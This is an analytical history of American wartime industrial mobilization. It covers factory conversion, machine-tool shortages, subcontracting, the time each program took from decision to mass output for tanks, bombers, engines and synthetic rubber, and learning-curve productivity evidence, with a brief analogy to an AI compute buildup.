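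Charles Wilson, the president of General Motors (not the General Electric executive of the same name), defended the companies in a public debate with Reuther in March 1942. According to the transcript, *Debate; Reuther Plan* (1942), he argued that Reuther had overstated the usable capacity and had not specified the plane he wanted to build. Wilson said that the armed services needed many types of aircraft and that very few of the large presses that formed car bodies could form wings and fuselages.

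Wilson was right about the weaknesses of the plan. By late 1940 the hard problem was making bombers, and 500 fighters a day would have consumed materials and labour that the bombers needed. But the plan's flaws don't make the companies' figure of 10 or 15 percent correct. They may have counted only tools that could switch with little alteration, whereas the 1942 total presumably included many that engineers had rebuilt or fitted with new attachments. Even so, the gap is large, and the Army Air Forces historians reasonably conclude that the companies, even if sincere, tended to minimize what they could do. The false estimate probably did less harm than the continued production of cars, because even a factory that could convert completely was of no use to the Army while it was still making cars.

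### The shortage of machine tools

Old and new factories competed for the same machine tools. In 1940 most of these came from about 200 firms, which employed fewer than 100 people each on average. Nearly every defense industry was ordering tools at once, and Britain needed them too. Delivery took six to twelve months.

The toolmakers hesitated to expand because they feared bankruptcy if orders stopped, and they would not build many tools for stock because customers might cancel. Contractors usually settled their main contract, for example for aircraft engines, before ordering tools, so the long wait for tools began when they already wanted to start work. Government surveys found spare tools across the country, but many owners kept them idle or used them on less urgent work in case they needed them later.

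These delays could leave an expensive building half empty. The Martin company's bomber plant at Omaha was supposed to have all its machine tools by 1 January 1942, but *The Production Record* reports that it had only half. Tank makers were also held back because the Army's Ordnance Department, which bought tanks, had lower priority than the Navy and the Air Corps.

The government eased the shortage by ordering machine tools itself. The DPC ordered $235 million of them in May 1941, and its orders peaked at $1.36 billion in 1942. It put common types into a pool from which contractors could buy or lease them. Toolmakers could then start work before anyone knew which factory would use the tools, and the government bore the risk that they would go unused. The aircraft industry had most of the tools it needed by the end of 1942, and by the middle of 1943 the country had a substantial surplus.

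A national surplus of machine tools did not help every plant. Chrysler's Dodge engine factory in Chicago needed more than 7,000 and still lacked a quarter of them in late 1943. Spare ordinary lathes are little help to a company waiting for a machine that drills one particular engine casting.

Factories could also produce more with the tools they had. Donald Nelson told the WPB's conference that second and third shifts were the best immediate source of extra output, because many plants ran their machines for far less than the 168 hours in a week. He acknowledged that extra shifts meant training new workers and negotiating with unions.

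Sometimes a manufacturer could redesign a military product to suit its tools. C. A. Woodruff, who led the WPB's conversion unit, described a company that made a million metal frames for women's handbags a week. Its machines pressed, bent and welded thin sheet metal. The owner came to Washington looking for war work and saw a charger, a device that loaded shells into a rapid-fire gun. He had no machines to mill and grind the casting in the Army's design or to turn its small parts, so he redesigned the charger in pressed steel, which his presses could shape. The new version weighed half as much as the casting and worked when the Army tested it at its Aberdeen proving ground.

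The story is a good example of conversion because the company changed the weapon more than the factory. But it depended on an owner who could redesign a gun part and an Army willing to accept his version. Woodruff also reported only a successful test, not a long production run. The United States had too few machines that could cut metal accurately and more punch presses, which stamp metal, than it could use. Woodruff conceded that the country had about 20 times as much idle punch-press capacity as officials knew how to use, so most owners of these machines had not found a similar solution.

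### Subcontracting and shared patents

Dividing a weapon into parts allowed more factories to help make it. One thermostat maker, which could not have built a whole tank, led a group of more than 20 subcontractors that made tank periscopes. Estimates of how much industry could convert therefore depended on how finely the main contractors were willing to divide the work.

British officials found manufacturers for weapon parts by a method they called "exploding" the weapon. They divided a tank into about 25,000 pieces, 5,000 of them different, put the parts on display and asked manufacturers which they could make. The Office for Emergency Management, which was urging American firms to copy the idea, reported that Britain could make 75 percent of its aircraft parts in plants it had not originally counted on for war work. The method required more transport, supervision and inspection, and sometimes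 raised the cost of the finished product by 10 percent. When two firms made the same part, both needed tools and gauges for it.

Some American companies divided their work just as thoroughly. One motor company with a contract for 20-millimetre guns did only 7 percent of the work in its own plant. An axle maker sent work to shops that already had suitable machines, and increased its output by 400 percent with almost no expansion. By July 1943 more than 22,000 companies in 43 states were working on the car industry's defense contracts.

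Aircraft companies were slower to accept subcontracting because they feared training future competitors. Early in 1940 Hamilton Standard told the Air Corps that it wanted to keep its monopoly on hydraulic propellers. Subcontractors eventually made about 30 percent of all airframes by weight, but some manufacturers complained that supervising so many suppliers took as much management as subcontracting saved. One survey found subcontracting more helpful for large sections of aircraft than for small parts.

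Contractors also needed one another's knowledge. Pratt & Whitney licensed Ford, Buick and other companies to build aircraft engines to its established designs, while its rival Wright generally preferred to enlarge its own factories. After Pearl Harbor the carmakers formed the Automotive Council for War Production, through which they shared production methods and patents. Knudsen had hoped that large companies would solve the engineering problems of a new weapon and pass the solutions to smaller ones, and Wanek judges that this largely happened.

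Sharing methods was a burden on the companies that knew the most. Philip Reed of the War Production Board said that any military contractor's methods should be available to any other, but that visitors had swamped some of the early gun makers. The engineers best able to teach newcomers were also keeping their own production lines running, and some firms asked whether the government wanted them to train others or to produce.

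### Design changes and the block system

Car companies made money by freezing a model's design for at least a year and spreading the cost of its special tools over hundreds of thousands of identical cars. But weapon designs kept changing in response to combat. A new gun position on a bomber could require new drawings, parts and tools, and a rearranged assembly line.

Ford's work on the B-24 shows how much engineering and retooling a car company could need to build aircraft. Wanek reports that Ford made 372 modifications to the initial design, which took 48,000 hours of engineering and 290,000 hours of retooling. In 1943, changes to the nose gun turret took another 53,456 hours of engineering and 208,271 hours of retooling.

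Those totals were small compared with the labour needed to build the planned number of bombers. In January 1943 Consolidated, the company that designed the B-24, needed 24,800 hours of labour to build one at San Diego. At that rate the 372 modifications took about as much labour as building 14 bombers, and the turret changes about as much as building 11. The government had planned for Willow Run to make 200 complete bombers a month, along with 150 sets of parts for other factories. But the hours came largely from engineers and toolmakers, who were much scarcer than assembly workers, and a badly timed change could stop the whole line.

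Ford reduced the stoppages by building bombers in fixed-size batches called blocks. Suppose the Army asked for a new gun mounting when Ford had completed 150 bombers in a block of 400. Ford would finish the other 250 to the old design while its engineers prepared tools for the new mounting, then introduce it on the first bomber of the next block. Ford could introduce several other changes at the same time, so that it disrupted the line only once.

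The disadvantage was that Ford knowingly built outdated bombers. The Army Air Forces dealt with this by modifying many aircraft after they left the factory. Its first modification centre opened at Cheyenne, Wyoming, in January 1942, and airlines ran many of the early centres because their maintenance shops had suitable equipment. There were eventually 28 centres, with more than 45,000 workers at the peak. Mechanics there added armour, guns, radios or fuel tanks according to where a plane would fight. Factory output figures overstate how many aircraft were ready for combat, since some still needed hundreds of hours of work.

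### Did 90 percent of manufacturing convert?

Pham states that about 90 percent of American manufacturing had converted by 1944, a version of an often-repeated claim. The car industry passed that level, but it was an extreme case because the government banned its main product. Many other industries did war work without converting, by selling their usual goods to the armed forces. Reed reported in February 1942, for example, that military demand for laundry machines about equalled the industry's entire peacetime output.

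The official record on aircraft also counts against the claim. Floor space in aircraft, engine and propeller plants grew from 13 million square feet in January 1940 to 175 million in December 1943, and most of the extra production came from plants or extensions built after 1939. For industry as a whole, the Office for Emergency Management estimated in early 1942 that the workers and machines that had produced $20 billion of the previous year's goods could switch to war production. It was also counting on new specialized plants to approach that year's goal of $40 billion of war production.

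The 1944 employment figures, which already made the claim doubtful, cover mining and construction as well as manufacturing. They put somewhat more than half of workers on military contracts. Manufacturing employed far more people than the other two combined, so counting it alone could not raise that share to anything like 90 percent. The share whose work had been converted must have been lower still, because those on military contracts included people in new plants and people making the same goods as before the war.

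The official record shows that the government provided 89 percent of the $3.84 billion invested in aircraft plants between 1940 and 1945. Before the war, the War Department also planned for civilian factories to make 90 percent of the munitions the Army would need. Writers repeating either figure could have turned it into a claim about converted factories, though that is only a guess.

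## How long did tanks and aircraft take from decision to mass output?

Chrysler's new tank plant near Detroit produced its first tank eight months after the company signed the contract, and reached its highest monthly output twenty months after that. An army that needs thousands of tanks has to wait closer to the full 28 months, although popular accounts of wartime speed tend to cite the first eight.

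Five dates are useful for comparing plants. The first two are the decision, when someone with authority chose to produce something, and the contract, which commits the money and names the manufacturer. The third is the first unit, which shows that the plant can make the product. The last two are when the plant reaches its planned rate, the output the government wanted when it ordered the plant, and when it reaches its peak, the highest output it ever achieved. The decision-to-output lag runs from the decision to the planned rate. It is the best single measure of speed because engineers can finish a first unit largely by hand, and the peak depends partly on when the customer stops wanting more.

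| Program | Decision | Contract | First unit | Planned rate | Peak | Decision-to-output lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detroit Tank Arsenal (Chrysler) | June 1940 | August 1940 | April 1941 | About 100 tanks a month, autumn 1941 | 907 a month, December 1942 | About 16 months |
| Merlin aircraft engine (Packard) | June 1940 | September 1940 | August 1941 | About 800 engines a month, second half of 1942 | About 1,900 a month, 1944 | A little over 2 years |
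| Willow Run bomber plant (Ford) | January 1941 | February 1941 | September 1942 | 200 complete bombers a month, late 1943 | About 500 a month, 1944 | Almost 3 years |
| Synthetic rubber (many firms) | January 1942 | Early 1942 | April 1942, from a plant begun in 1941 | About 800,000 tons a year, 1944 | About 820,000 tons in 1945 | About 2½ years |

### The tank arsenal

*Enough and On Time* (Bos and Talbot, 2001) gives the fullest timetable for the Detroit plant. Less than a week into his government job, William Knudsen telephoned K. T. Keller, the president of Chrysler, and asked whether the company could make tanks. According to legend, Keller said yes and asked where he could see one. His engineers went to the Army's arsenal at Rock Island, Illinois, saw a tank for the first time, and took home the drawings of the newest model, the M2A1. They built a full-size wooden copy in four and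 a half weeks.

Chrysler and the Army signed the contract on 15 August 1940. Workers began preparing the site, a hundred acres of farmland, on 11 September and put up the first steel two months later. In late January 1941 they started moving in heavy machinery although the building still lacked its last wall. A steam locomotive heated the plant for several weeks because its power station was not ready.

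The Army decided that the M2A1 was obsolete, so Chrysler and Army engineers developed a larger tank, the M3, while builders put up the factory that would make it. The first M3 moved under its own power on 11 April 1941. If Chrysler had waited for a settled design before starting the building, or for a finished building before ordering tools, the first tank would have come much later.

*Supporting Our Troops. Defending Our Nation* (2014), a history by TACOM, the command that now manages the Army's vehicles, dates the plant's completion to January 1941. By Pearl Harbor, eleven months later, the plant had delivered only about 500 tanks. It had made almost none before the summer, so its output must have passed the original target of about 100 a month some time in the autumn.

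After Pearl Harbor the government asked Chrysler for 1,000 tanks a month. Construction of a second assembly bay began in March 1942, and the plant had delivered 2,000 tanks by late April. It switched to a new model, the M4 Sherman, that July without stopping production. Its highest monthly output was 907 tanks, in December 1942. Chrysler met its 1940 target in about 16 months but never reached the 1,000 a month requested in 1941, so whether the plant was on time depends on which target is used.

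### Why Willow Run took longer

Ford executives visited Consolidated's bomber factory in San Diego in January 1941 and concluded that they could build the B-24 on an assembly line. The government at first wanted Ford only to make sets of parts for other companies to assemble, but later that year agreed to let it build complete bombers. Builders broke ground at Willow Run in April 1941. The plant produced its first complete bomber in September 1942, about 20 months after the decision, and Ford had finished only 56 by the end of that year.

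Correll (2013), in *Roosevelt Builds the Arsenal*, blames the Army, which ordered 575 major design changes in the plant's first year. Those changes certainly caused a large part of the trouble, but Ford's own choices also delayed the early bombers. Consolidated's workers fitted many parts by hand, so its drawings lacked details that a mass producer needed, and Ford's engineers had to redraw them. Ford then stamped parts with heavy steel dies, where aircraft companies used softer ones. Steel dies took longer to make and were expensive to alter, so they were worth the effort only if the plant made very large numbers of bombers.

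Labour was the other great difficulty. The plant was about 30 miles from Detroit, with little housing nearby, and rationing of tyres and gasoline made the daily drive hard. Many workers left soon after Ford trained them. The company eased the shortage in 1943 by moving part of the work to its other factories.

Willow Run eventually produced on the scale Ford had promised. Correll puts its best rate at 500 bombers a month, though that may include sets of parts. Ford built 6,791 complete B-24s and 1,893 sets for assembly elsewhere, about half of all B-24s made in the war. Yet the established aircraft companies built more than 70 percent of American military aircraft, and Ford's plant contributed almost nothing in 1942, when bombers were scarcest.

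### An engine under licence and a new chemical industry

Packard had an advantage over Chrysler and Ford because the engine it was to build, the Rolls-Royce Merlin used in Britain's Spitfire fighter, was already in service. Packard did not have to design anything or wait for the Army to choose a design. Knudsen had first offered the work to Ford in June 1940, but Henry Ford refused to make engines for Britain. Packard signed a contract in September to build 9,000 engines, two-thirds of them for the British.

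Packard took almost a year to run its first Merlin engines, even though the design was already proven. It had to redraw the British plans for American workshops while keeping the British screw threads, so that mechanics could swap parts between engines from either country. The company made 45 Merlins in 1941, 7,251 in 1942, 12,292 in 1943 and 22,969 in 1944. Output averaged about 600 a month in 1942 and was rising steeply, so Packard probably passed its planned 800 a month in the second half of that year. That fits the roughly 23 months that a car-engine factory normally took to reach full production of aircraft engines. Starting with a proven design evidently saved Packard design time but did not much shorten tooling and training.

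Rubber differed because the United States had hardly any industry to convert. Japan's conquest of Southeast Asia in early 1942 cut off about nine-tenths of the American supply, and Correll notes that a single B-17 bomber needed half a ton. Chemists knew how to make a substitute from butadiene and styrene. German companies had produced it in quantity in the 1930s, but American companies had made very little.

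The government ordered four small synthetic-rubber plants in 1941. In January 1942 it raised the program to 400,000 tons a year, and within a few months to about 800,000. The first rubber came in April from a plant that Firestone had begun before Pearl Harbor, so the three months from January to April understate how long production took to start. The country made about 22,000 tons of synthetic rubber of all kinds in 1942, 230,000 in 1943 and 760,000 in 1944.

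A shortage of butadiene delayed the early plants. Oil companies wanted to make it from petroleum, while senators from farm states wanted to use alcohol from grain. The government used both methods. Making butadiene from alcohol was more expensive, but the plants were simpler and opened sooner, and they supplied most of the butadiene in 1943.

While the rubber plants were being built, the country relied on its rubber stockpile and on rationing. Correll explains that the government rationed gasoline mainly to save tyres. These measures did not speed up construction, but they helped the country get through the delay. The Air Corps could not have relied on a stockpile in the same way while it waited for heavy bombers.

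These four programs all succeeded, which is partly why historians remember them. A fairer sample would include plants that finished too late to matter. Hacker reports that many of the ammunition plants built early in the war never ran long enough to reach peak efficiency, and that some cut production within months of opening.

### Tanks and aircraft by year

National output figures are less affected by unusual events at single plants. The tank figures below are the Army's. Gropman gives 309 tanks for 1940, compared with the Army's 331, and explains that such totals usually differ because compilers start and stop counting at different dates. The aircraft figures come from the official record of factory deliveries in *Aircraft and Equipment* and include some planes that the United States paid for in Canada.

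| Year | Tanks | Military aircraft | Heavy and very heavy bombers | Trainers as a share of aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1940 | 331 | 6,028 | 61 | 45% |
| 1941 | 4,052 | 19,445 | 319 | 48% |
| 1942 | 24,997 | 47,675 | 2,618 | 37% |
| 1943 | 29,497 | 85,433 | 9,616 | 23% |
| 1944 | 17,565 | 95,272 | 16,334 | 8% |
| 1945 (aircraft to August) | 11,968 | 45,377 | 6,706 | 3% |

In the summer of 1940 the Army had a newly created armored force and almost no equipment for it. Tank output was still modest in the second half of 1941, when Time's *Tanks Please* reported about 400 tanks a month, which it described as well ahead of the Army's original estimates. Time's *Army Good Old Ordnance* reported about 25 a day, with 100 a day expected by spring.

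Tank targets grew faster than output. In November 1941 American officials were working to a schedule of 2,000 medium and 800 light tanks a month, or 33,600 a year, according to the Gisborne Herald's *U.S. Tank Output* (1941). In January 1942 Roosevelt called for 45,000 tanks that year and 75,000 the next. Industry built just over half of the 1942 target and about two-fifths of the 1943 target.

By 1943, a lack of factories no longer limited tank output. American plants could have built 7,705 tanks a month, but actual output peaked at about 4,000. A year at full capacity would have produced more than 92,000 tanks, which exceeds the total for the whole war. The Army no longer wanted so many, because the feasibility dispute had forced it to plan for fewer armored divisions, as Hacker notes, and other programs had better uses for the steel. The capacity figure may also be too high, because each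 tank needed an engine and a transmission, and no one tested whether suppliers could have delivered 7,705 sets a month.

The first tanks were useful long before mass output. Defense Media Network's *Thanks for the Tanks, Yanks* recounts that about 167 American-built M3s, which the British called Grants, fought at Gazala in Libya in May 1942 and surprised Rommel. That was 21 months after Chrysler signed its contract. Britain eventually received 30 percent of American tanks.

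Aircraft output began from a low base. AIA's *Aviation Facts and Figures 1945* (1945) records an output of only 143 military aircraft in January 1939. According to *The Production Record*, the industry made about 13,000 aircraft in 1940, but fewer than half were military. In March 1944, the peak month of the war, it delivered just over 9,100 military planes.

The early yearly totals overstate how much fighting power the factories produced. Of the 19,445 aircraft built in 1941, nearly half were trainers and only 319 were heavy bombers. Building trainers first made sense, since pilots need to learn before they fight and trainers are much easier to make. But an estimate of American speed based on the 1941 total would be far too optimistic about bombers. After 1942 the totals understate the growth in fighting power, because aircraft output doubled between 1942 and 1944 while output of heavy and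 very heavy bombers rose more than sixfold.

### When did the clock start?

The time from decision to mass output varies by years depending on which date counts as the decision, and at least three are plausible. In November 1938, a few weeks after the Munich agreement let Germany take part of Czechoslovakia, Roosevelt told his advisers that he wanted a major buildup of the Air Corps. In May 1940, as France was collapsing, he called for 50,000 planes. In December 1941, Japan attacked Pearl Harbor.

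| Milestone | Months from November 1938 | Months from May 1940 | Months from December 1941 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft output at a rate of 50,000 a year (about August 1942) | 45 | 27 | 8 |
| Best month for tanks (about December 1942) | 49 | 31 | 12 |
| Peak of munitions as a whole (about November 1943) | 60 | 42 | 23 |
| Best month for aircraft (March 1944) | 64 | 46 | 27 |

Measuring from 1938 is more reasonable than that year's small output suggests. Britain and France were buying American aircraft, and Hacker reports that their orders in 1938 were five times as large as those of the American services. They also offered to pay for new engine factories. Manufacturers still needed about two years to fill the orders, and had delivered only a fraction by the time Germany invaded France. But the orders gave aircraft companies money and experience they would otherwise have lacked in 1940.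 The 1938 date suits a comparison with an industry that starts small and has to grow on ordinary commercial demand because voters won't let the government do much.

Large-scale funding began in 1940. Congress gave the Army more than $34 billion between then and Pearl Harbor, more than the United States had spent on the whole of the First World War. Gropman puts spending on factory construction at about $2 billion in 1940, more than $4 billion in 1941 and almost $8.5 billion in 1942, with a decline after the third quarter of that year. Munitions output peaked a little over a year after construction did. The Army's history of wartime logistics, which Hacker cites, likewise found that capacity did not rise until one to two years after Congress had funded it.

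May 1940 is also an ambiguous starting point. Roosevelt publicly set a goal of 50,000 planes without listing models, and no factory can tool up for an unspecified plane. *The Army Air Forces in World War II* records that twelve days after the speech the Chief of Staff approved a plan for an operating force of 2,726 combat planes by the end of 1941. For some months, then, the government's program was much smaller than its goal. Counting from May includes this hesitation, which is appropriate for measuring the time from political alarm to output, but the time from a firm order to output starts later.

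Counting from Pearl Harbor makes the buildup look fastest and is the easiest to misuse. Industry reached Roosevelt's 50,000-plane rate eight months after the attack because so many of the new plants were already standing. The date is still useful for measuring how much faster output rises when a government gains compulsory powers over an economy already well into its buildup.

May 1940 is the best of the three starting dates for a new industrial program that begins with plenty of money, some spare capacity and only limited powers. Counting from then, output took a little over two years to reach a very ambitious rate and three and a half to reach a general peak. For AI, the right starting date depends on what the country already has under way when it decides. A government that took control of an industry with many data centres half built would be closer to the American position in December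 1941. A state that left a long-standing treaty limit on compute, after its suppliers had closed plants for lack of orders, might be in a worse position than the United States in 1938.

Counted from May 1940, the planners' forecast of 18 months ran to November 1941. By then Chrysler was making tanks at its original rate, and by the end of the year the Army had at least one ammunition plant of every essential type in operation. The forecast was quite good as an estimate of how long it takes to get new plants running, but about two years too short for when the armed forces would have what they needed. The planners of the Victory Program, the first full estimate of what it would take to defeat Germany and Japan, made a better forecast in the autumn of 1941, when they expected to complete the program in the spring of 1944.

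Gropman is more impressed by how quickly American industry reached peak output than by how much it produced. That seems right, as long as "quickly" is understood to mean a matter of years.

### What the trial orders saved

Before the war, the Army had looked for ways to shorten this lag. One was the educational order, a small contract with a civilian company for a military item that was difficult to make. The company bought the tools and gauges, trained a few workers, and made enough pieces to show that they met military standards. It would then already know how to make the item if war came. The Army also paid for production studies, in which a manufacturer worked out on paper how it would make an item and where production might stall.

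Congress refused to pay for educational orders at least four times in the 1920s and 1930s before approving them in 1938. Nearly 300 companies benefited over the next two years. Officials told the Senate that about 85 percent of the money bought usable goods and manufacturing equipment, and only 15 percent went to training workers.

Winchester, the gunmaker, later estimated that its educational orders saved it a year in expanding production of the M1, the Army's standard rifle. Army officials thought that production studies saved at least three months. According to Hacker, more than 90 percent of wartime ordnance contracts went to firms the Army had surveyed before the war.

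Saving a year matters a great deal when the whole lag may be only two or three, but the figure is Winchester's own guess about what would have happened without the orders. Winchester already made rifles, so it had less to learn than a typewriter company would have. The survey figure shows that the Army knew where to place its contracts, but not how many months this saved.

An educational order can shorten only part of the delay. Suppose a company would need 24 months to reach full production: eight to learn how to make the item and 16 to wait for a building and machinery. An educational order might remove most of the eight months, but not much of the 16 unless the government also bought the machinery for mass production in advance, which would have cost far more than Congress was willing to spend in 1938. Chrysler had never made a tank, yet it produced one eight months after signing its contract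 because the Army paid for a complete factory and its tools.

### Did output keep up with demand?

Hacker argues that production often fell short of military needs throughout the war. In 1942 the armed forces were short of almost everything. The planners of the North African landings had to choose between a small, fully equipped force and a larger one with half its equipment, and they chose the larger. A lack of weapons and supplies prevented a major ground campaign in the Pacific for much of that year. Even at the height of production, in 1943 and 1944, the number of available landing craft determined when and where the Allies could invade.

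Allied needs added to the demand for equipment. In 1943, Britain, the Soviet Union and other allies wanted almost two-thirds as much from the Army's Ordnance Department as the American Army did. Over the war, the Army handed over enough equipment for 101 American divisions. Roosevelt's advisers thought this worthwhile because the allies were already fighting, but it left American units with less equipment for training.

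An army always asks for more than it gets, so a shortfall against its requests is weak evidence of failure. Delayed invasions and half-equipped troops are better evidence, and Hacker cites enough of both to support his conclusion, although he acknowledges that poor shipping and distribution caused some of the shortages at the front.

The buildup also left enormous surpluses. The Army later estimated that only half of the 21 million tons of ammunition produced went overseas, and that troops fired less than a quarter of that half in combat, or less than an eighth of the total. Much of the excess was small-arms ammunition, whose consumption planners had badly overestimated.

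The Army made the opposite mistake with heavy artillery. Troops used fewer large shells than expected in the early campaigns, so it cut production and shifted capacity to smaller ones. After the Normandy landings, it needed more large shells than the remaining factories could make. By late 1944 commanders in Europe were rationing shells while manufacturers rebuilt the capacity they had given up, and the Army was still putting up new plants for artillery ammunition when Germany surrendered. Although the country had by then been making munitions on a huge scale for more than two years, it had to wait for those shells much as it had waited for its first tanks.

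## Why did output rise so fast once the plants were running?

American arms makers raised output both by using more labour, machinery and materials and by getting more out of what they already had. How much each contributed matters to anyone hoping to repeat their growth, because a country can add workers and machines only if it has them to spare, but an industry may be able to improve its methods even when it has no spare capacity.

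Aircraft plants kept good enough records for a rough answer. Ilzetzki (2023), in *Learning by Necessity*, found that hours worked and floor space each grew to about 2.5 times their January 1942 level, while the number of aircraft produced grew to 3.5 times its level that month. Output per unit of input therefore rose by about 40 percent, and additional inputs account for most of the growth. When output is measured by the weight of the aircraft instead, better use of inputs contributed at least as much as additional inputs did. Both measures are imperfect, since a trainer counts the same as a heavy bomber in the first, and the second is accurate only if every pound is equally hard to build.

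### Idle workers, longer shifts and new floor space

The most obvious unused resource was the 8.1 million Americans without jobs in 1940. Factories also had idle machinery after a decade of weak demand, and their methods had improved during that decade. In *The Great Depression's Hidden Economic Miracle*, Field (2026) argues that the 1930s were the most technologically progressive decade of the twentieth century, so the economy could produce far more in 1941 than in 1929. Some of the rapid growth after 1940 was the delayed result of that progress.

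Unemployment had nearly disappeared by the time of Pearl Harbor, when most of the war production still lay ahead. In *The economic consequences of U.S. mobilization for the Second World War* (2025), Field calculates that the country had by then spent barely 5 percent of what it would spend on defense from 1940 to 1945, adjusted for inflation, and had finished only one in twelve of the aircraft. The idle workers and machines of 1940 let the country start building arms factories without giving up cars and refrigerators, but they cannot explain most of what those factories later made.

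After 1941 the extra workers came from civilian industries and from people who had not been looking for jobs, including women, teenagers and the retired. Meanwhile, the armed forces took men out of the workforce, growing from 1.6 million in 1941 to more than 12 million in 1945. Field doubts that replacing these men with inexperienced workers lowered productivity much, because experienced car workers were also new to building bombers.

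A small industry can multiply its output by drawing workers and machines from other industries, even when the whole economy grows slowly. Ships, aircraft and other transport equipment, excluding cars, rose from 2.2 percent of manufacturing output in 1941 to 20.7 percent in 1944 (Field 2018, *World War II and the Growth of U.S. Potential Output*). Even if total manufacturing output had not grown, that shift would have raised their output more than ninefold. An industry that already takes a large share of a country's engineers, power and capital cannot grow this way for long.

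Longer hours helped mainly in the first year. Ilzetzki compared the hours each plant worked with the hours it would have worked if its busiest shift had run day and night all week. The typical aircraft plant used about 35 percent of that capacity in peacetime and 52 percent at its peak in late 1942. Its production workers averaged nearly 50 hours a week that year. In 1943 plants used less of their capacity and the working week settled at about 45 hours, yet output kept climbing. By then new buildings were coming into use, typically nine months after the money for them was spent, and the plants had begun to work more efficiently.

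### Foreign orders and a safe supply base

Britain and France had begun paying for this expansion in 1938, before the United States was ready to, and some of their money went directly into new factories. British demand also shaped what the companies made. Fighter production boomed in 1940 and 1941 largely to supply the Allies, and the P-51 Mustang began as a design for the British. The United States eventually built more than 15,000 Mustangs.

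The foreign orders were small compared with later ones, and they mattered mainly because they came early. A company that had trained foremen and found suppliers to build a few hundred aircraft for Britain could use the same foremen and suppliers when the American Army wanted thousands. For a modern buildup, the equivalent would be large commercial orders placed before the emergency begins.

American factories also had secure supplies of most of what they needed. The country produced more than half of the world's oil and more steel than any other nation, although it had to replace its imported rubber. Its factories were also out of range of enemy bombers, and a review of Field's work on the history website Bunk calls this distance from the fighting America's greatest advantage. German aircraft makers had to scatter their plants under Allied bombing, while Ford could put Willow Run's whole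 assembly line under one roof. The factories were as safe in 1941 as in 1943, so safety cannot explain why output grew faster in 1943, but building such large plants would have been risky without it.

### The learning curve

Engineers had noticed before the war that each aircraft of a given model took less labour than the one before. A learning curve describes this fall in cost or labour as total output grows. The usual formula is:

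Hours for aircraft number N = hours for the first aircraft × N^(−b)

The exponent b measures how fast the labour needed per unit falls as cumulative output grows. Chodorow-Reich (2021), in *Discussion*, quotes the economist Kenneth Arrow, who in 1962 gave b as one-third for airframes (aircraft bodies without engines). At that value, each doubling of cumulative output cuts the labour per airframe by about 21 percent.

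Suppose the first bomber takes 100,000 hours of labor. The second takes about 79,000, the fourth 63,000, the eighth 50,000 and the thousandth 10,000. A workforce that supplies a million hours a month could build ten bombers a month at the start and 100 a month by the thousandth bomber.

The hours needed per bomber fall quickly at first and then more slowly, because each doubling of cumulative output takes more aircraft than the last. At 100 bombers a month, a plant takes one month to go from its hundredth bomber to its two-hundredth, but ten months to go from its thousandth to its two-thousandth. To halve the hours again, from 10,000 to 5,000, it has to reach its eight-thousandth bomber, which at that rate would take almost six years from the thousandth. A new plant can therefore improve much faster than an established one. Chipmakers also have a learning curve, though it works differently.

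The formula doesn't explain why hours fall as more aircraft are built. Workers might become more skilled, managers might reorganize the line, or new machines might arrive. Some costs also fall because technology improves elsewhere. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2022), in *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?*, studied a large collection of American military products and concluded that production experience and outside technical progress contributed about equally to the wartime fall in unit costs. If so, a government that doubles its orders can speed up only part of the fall.

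High productivity can also cause high output. The Army and Navy wanted aircraft quickly, so they had reason to order from the plants that were already most efficient. Those plants then built the most aircraft. A chart of all the plants would show high output alongside high productivity even if nobody had learned from experience.

### Testing whether orders raised productivity

Ilzetzki, an economist at the London School of Economics, tried to avoid this problem by using monthly reports that every aircraft manufacturer had to file with the Army Air Forces. The reports cover 61 plants and 83 aircraft models. For each model a plant made, they list the hours of direct labour that went into the last aircraft delivered that month, including work by outside suppliers. They also list the plant's floor space and shifts. Officials often audited the reports, which they used to check costs and schedules.

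He needed changes in orders that didn't depend on a plant's efficiency, and he found them in military strategy. In August 1943, for example, the Army Air Forces lost 60 of 376 bombers in a raid on Schweinfurt in Germany, beyond the range of their fighter escorts. The loss strengthened the case for building more fighters as escorts, so a fighter factory could expect more orders regardless of its own performance.

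Ilzetzki sorted aircraft into six broad types, such as bombers, fighters and transports. To predict a plant's output of a given fighter, he used how many fighters all the other plants made that month. He then tested whether production lines with a predicted rise in output went on to have higher productivity than other lines. He measured productivity as total factor productivity (TFP), which is output per combined unit of labour and capital.

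The latest version, *Learning by Necessity* (2024), estimates that a 1 percent increase in demand raises a production line's TFP by 0.50 percent after a year, with a statistical margin of error from roughly 0.3 to 0.7. Ilzetzki's estimate was 0.2 percent in a 2021 presentation and a third of a percent in 2023, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size. The result also depends heavily on using strategy to predict orders. When he compares the plants' actual output with their later productivity, allowing for recent production, he finds almost no effect. One reason he suggests is that officials sometimes sent work to areas with spare labour, where plants may have been less productive. That is plausible, but the study offers little other evidence to anyone who doubts the strategy method.

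He also could not tell whether plants improved because they had built many aircraft in the past or because they were building many now, since the two moved together too closely. The learning-curve formula assumes that past output drives the improvement. If current output matters more, a plant could lose much of its gain when its orders are cut.

### Why stretched plants improved most

The gains were largest in plants that were already short of capacity. A 1 percent rise in demand raised total factor productivity by about 0.50 percent in plants that started with above-average use of their machinery and buildings, compared with 0.27 percent in plants that started below average. Ilzetzki calls this "learning by necessity".

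His explanation is that managers with spare capacity have an easier option than reorganizing the factory. A plant with one shift can meet a larger order by adding a second. A plant that already runs late into the night has to pay overtime, typically 50 percent above normal wages, or wear out its machines faster. Reorganizing is expensive and disruptive, but it may be the cheaper choice for a plant already running late.

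He found similar differences when he identified heavily used plants by long working weeks, high local wages or official reports of labour shortages. These plants were also older, though, and an older company might respond differently to a big order for reasons unrelated to heavy use. The difference remains when he allows for age, but his method predicts orders only weakly in that test, so the result is inconclusive.

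Histories of individual plants help explain the rise. Boeing's Seattle plant was one of the most heavily used in the country in early 1942 and could not find enough workers, but its output per hour on the B-17 bomber rose by 240 percent between Pearl Harbor and the end of the war. Managers divided the aircraft into more sections so that more people could work on it at once without getting in each other's way. They also closed the central store for finished parts and sent small batches straight to where workers needed them. The workers had not become more skilled, as many of the craftsmen who built the first B-17s had joined the forces or become supervisors, and their replacements had often never worked in a factory.

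Douglas, in Santa Monica, introduced three-dimensional drawings that new workers could follow without training in blueprints. At North American's bomber plant in Kansas City, employees worked ten-hour shifts six days a week, and 8.2 percent were absent on an average day in early 1943. Managers gave them a second day off and rewarded good attendance, and by 1945 absence had fallen to 3.2 percent. Across the industry, the typical plant sent out 10 percent of its assembly work before Pearl Harbor and about 30 percent later in the war.

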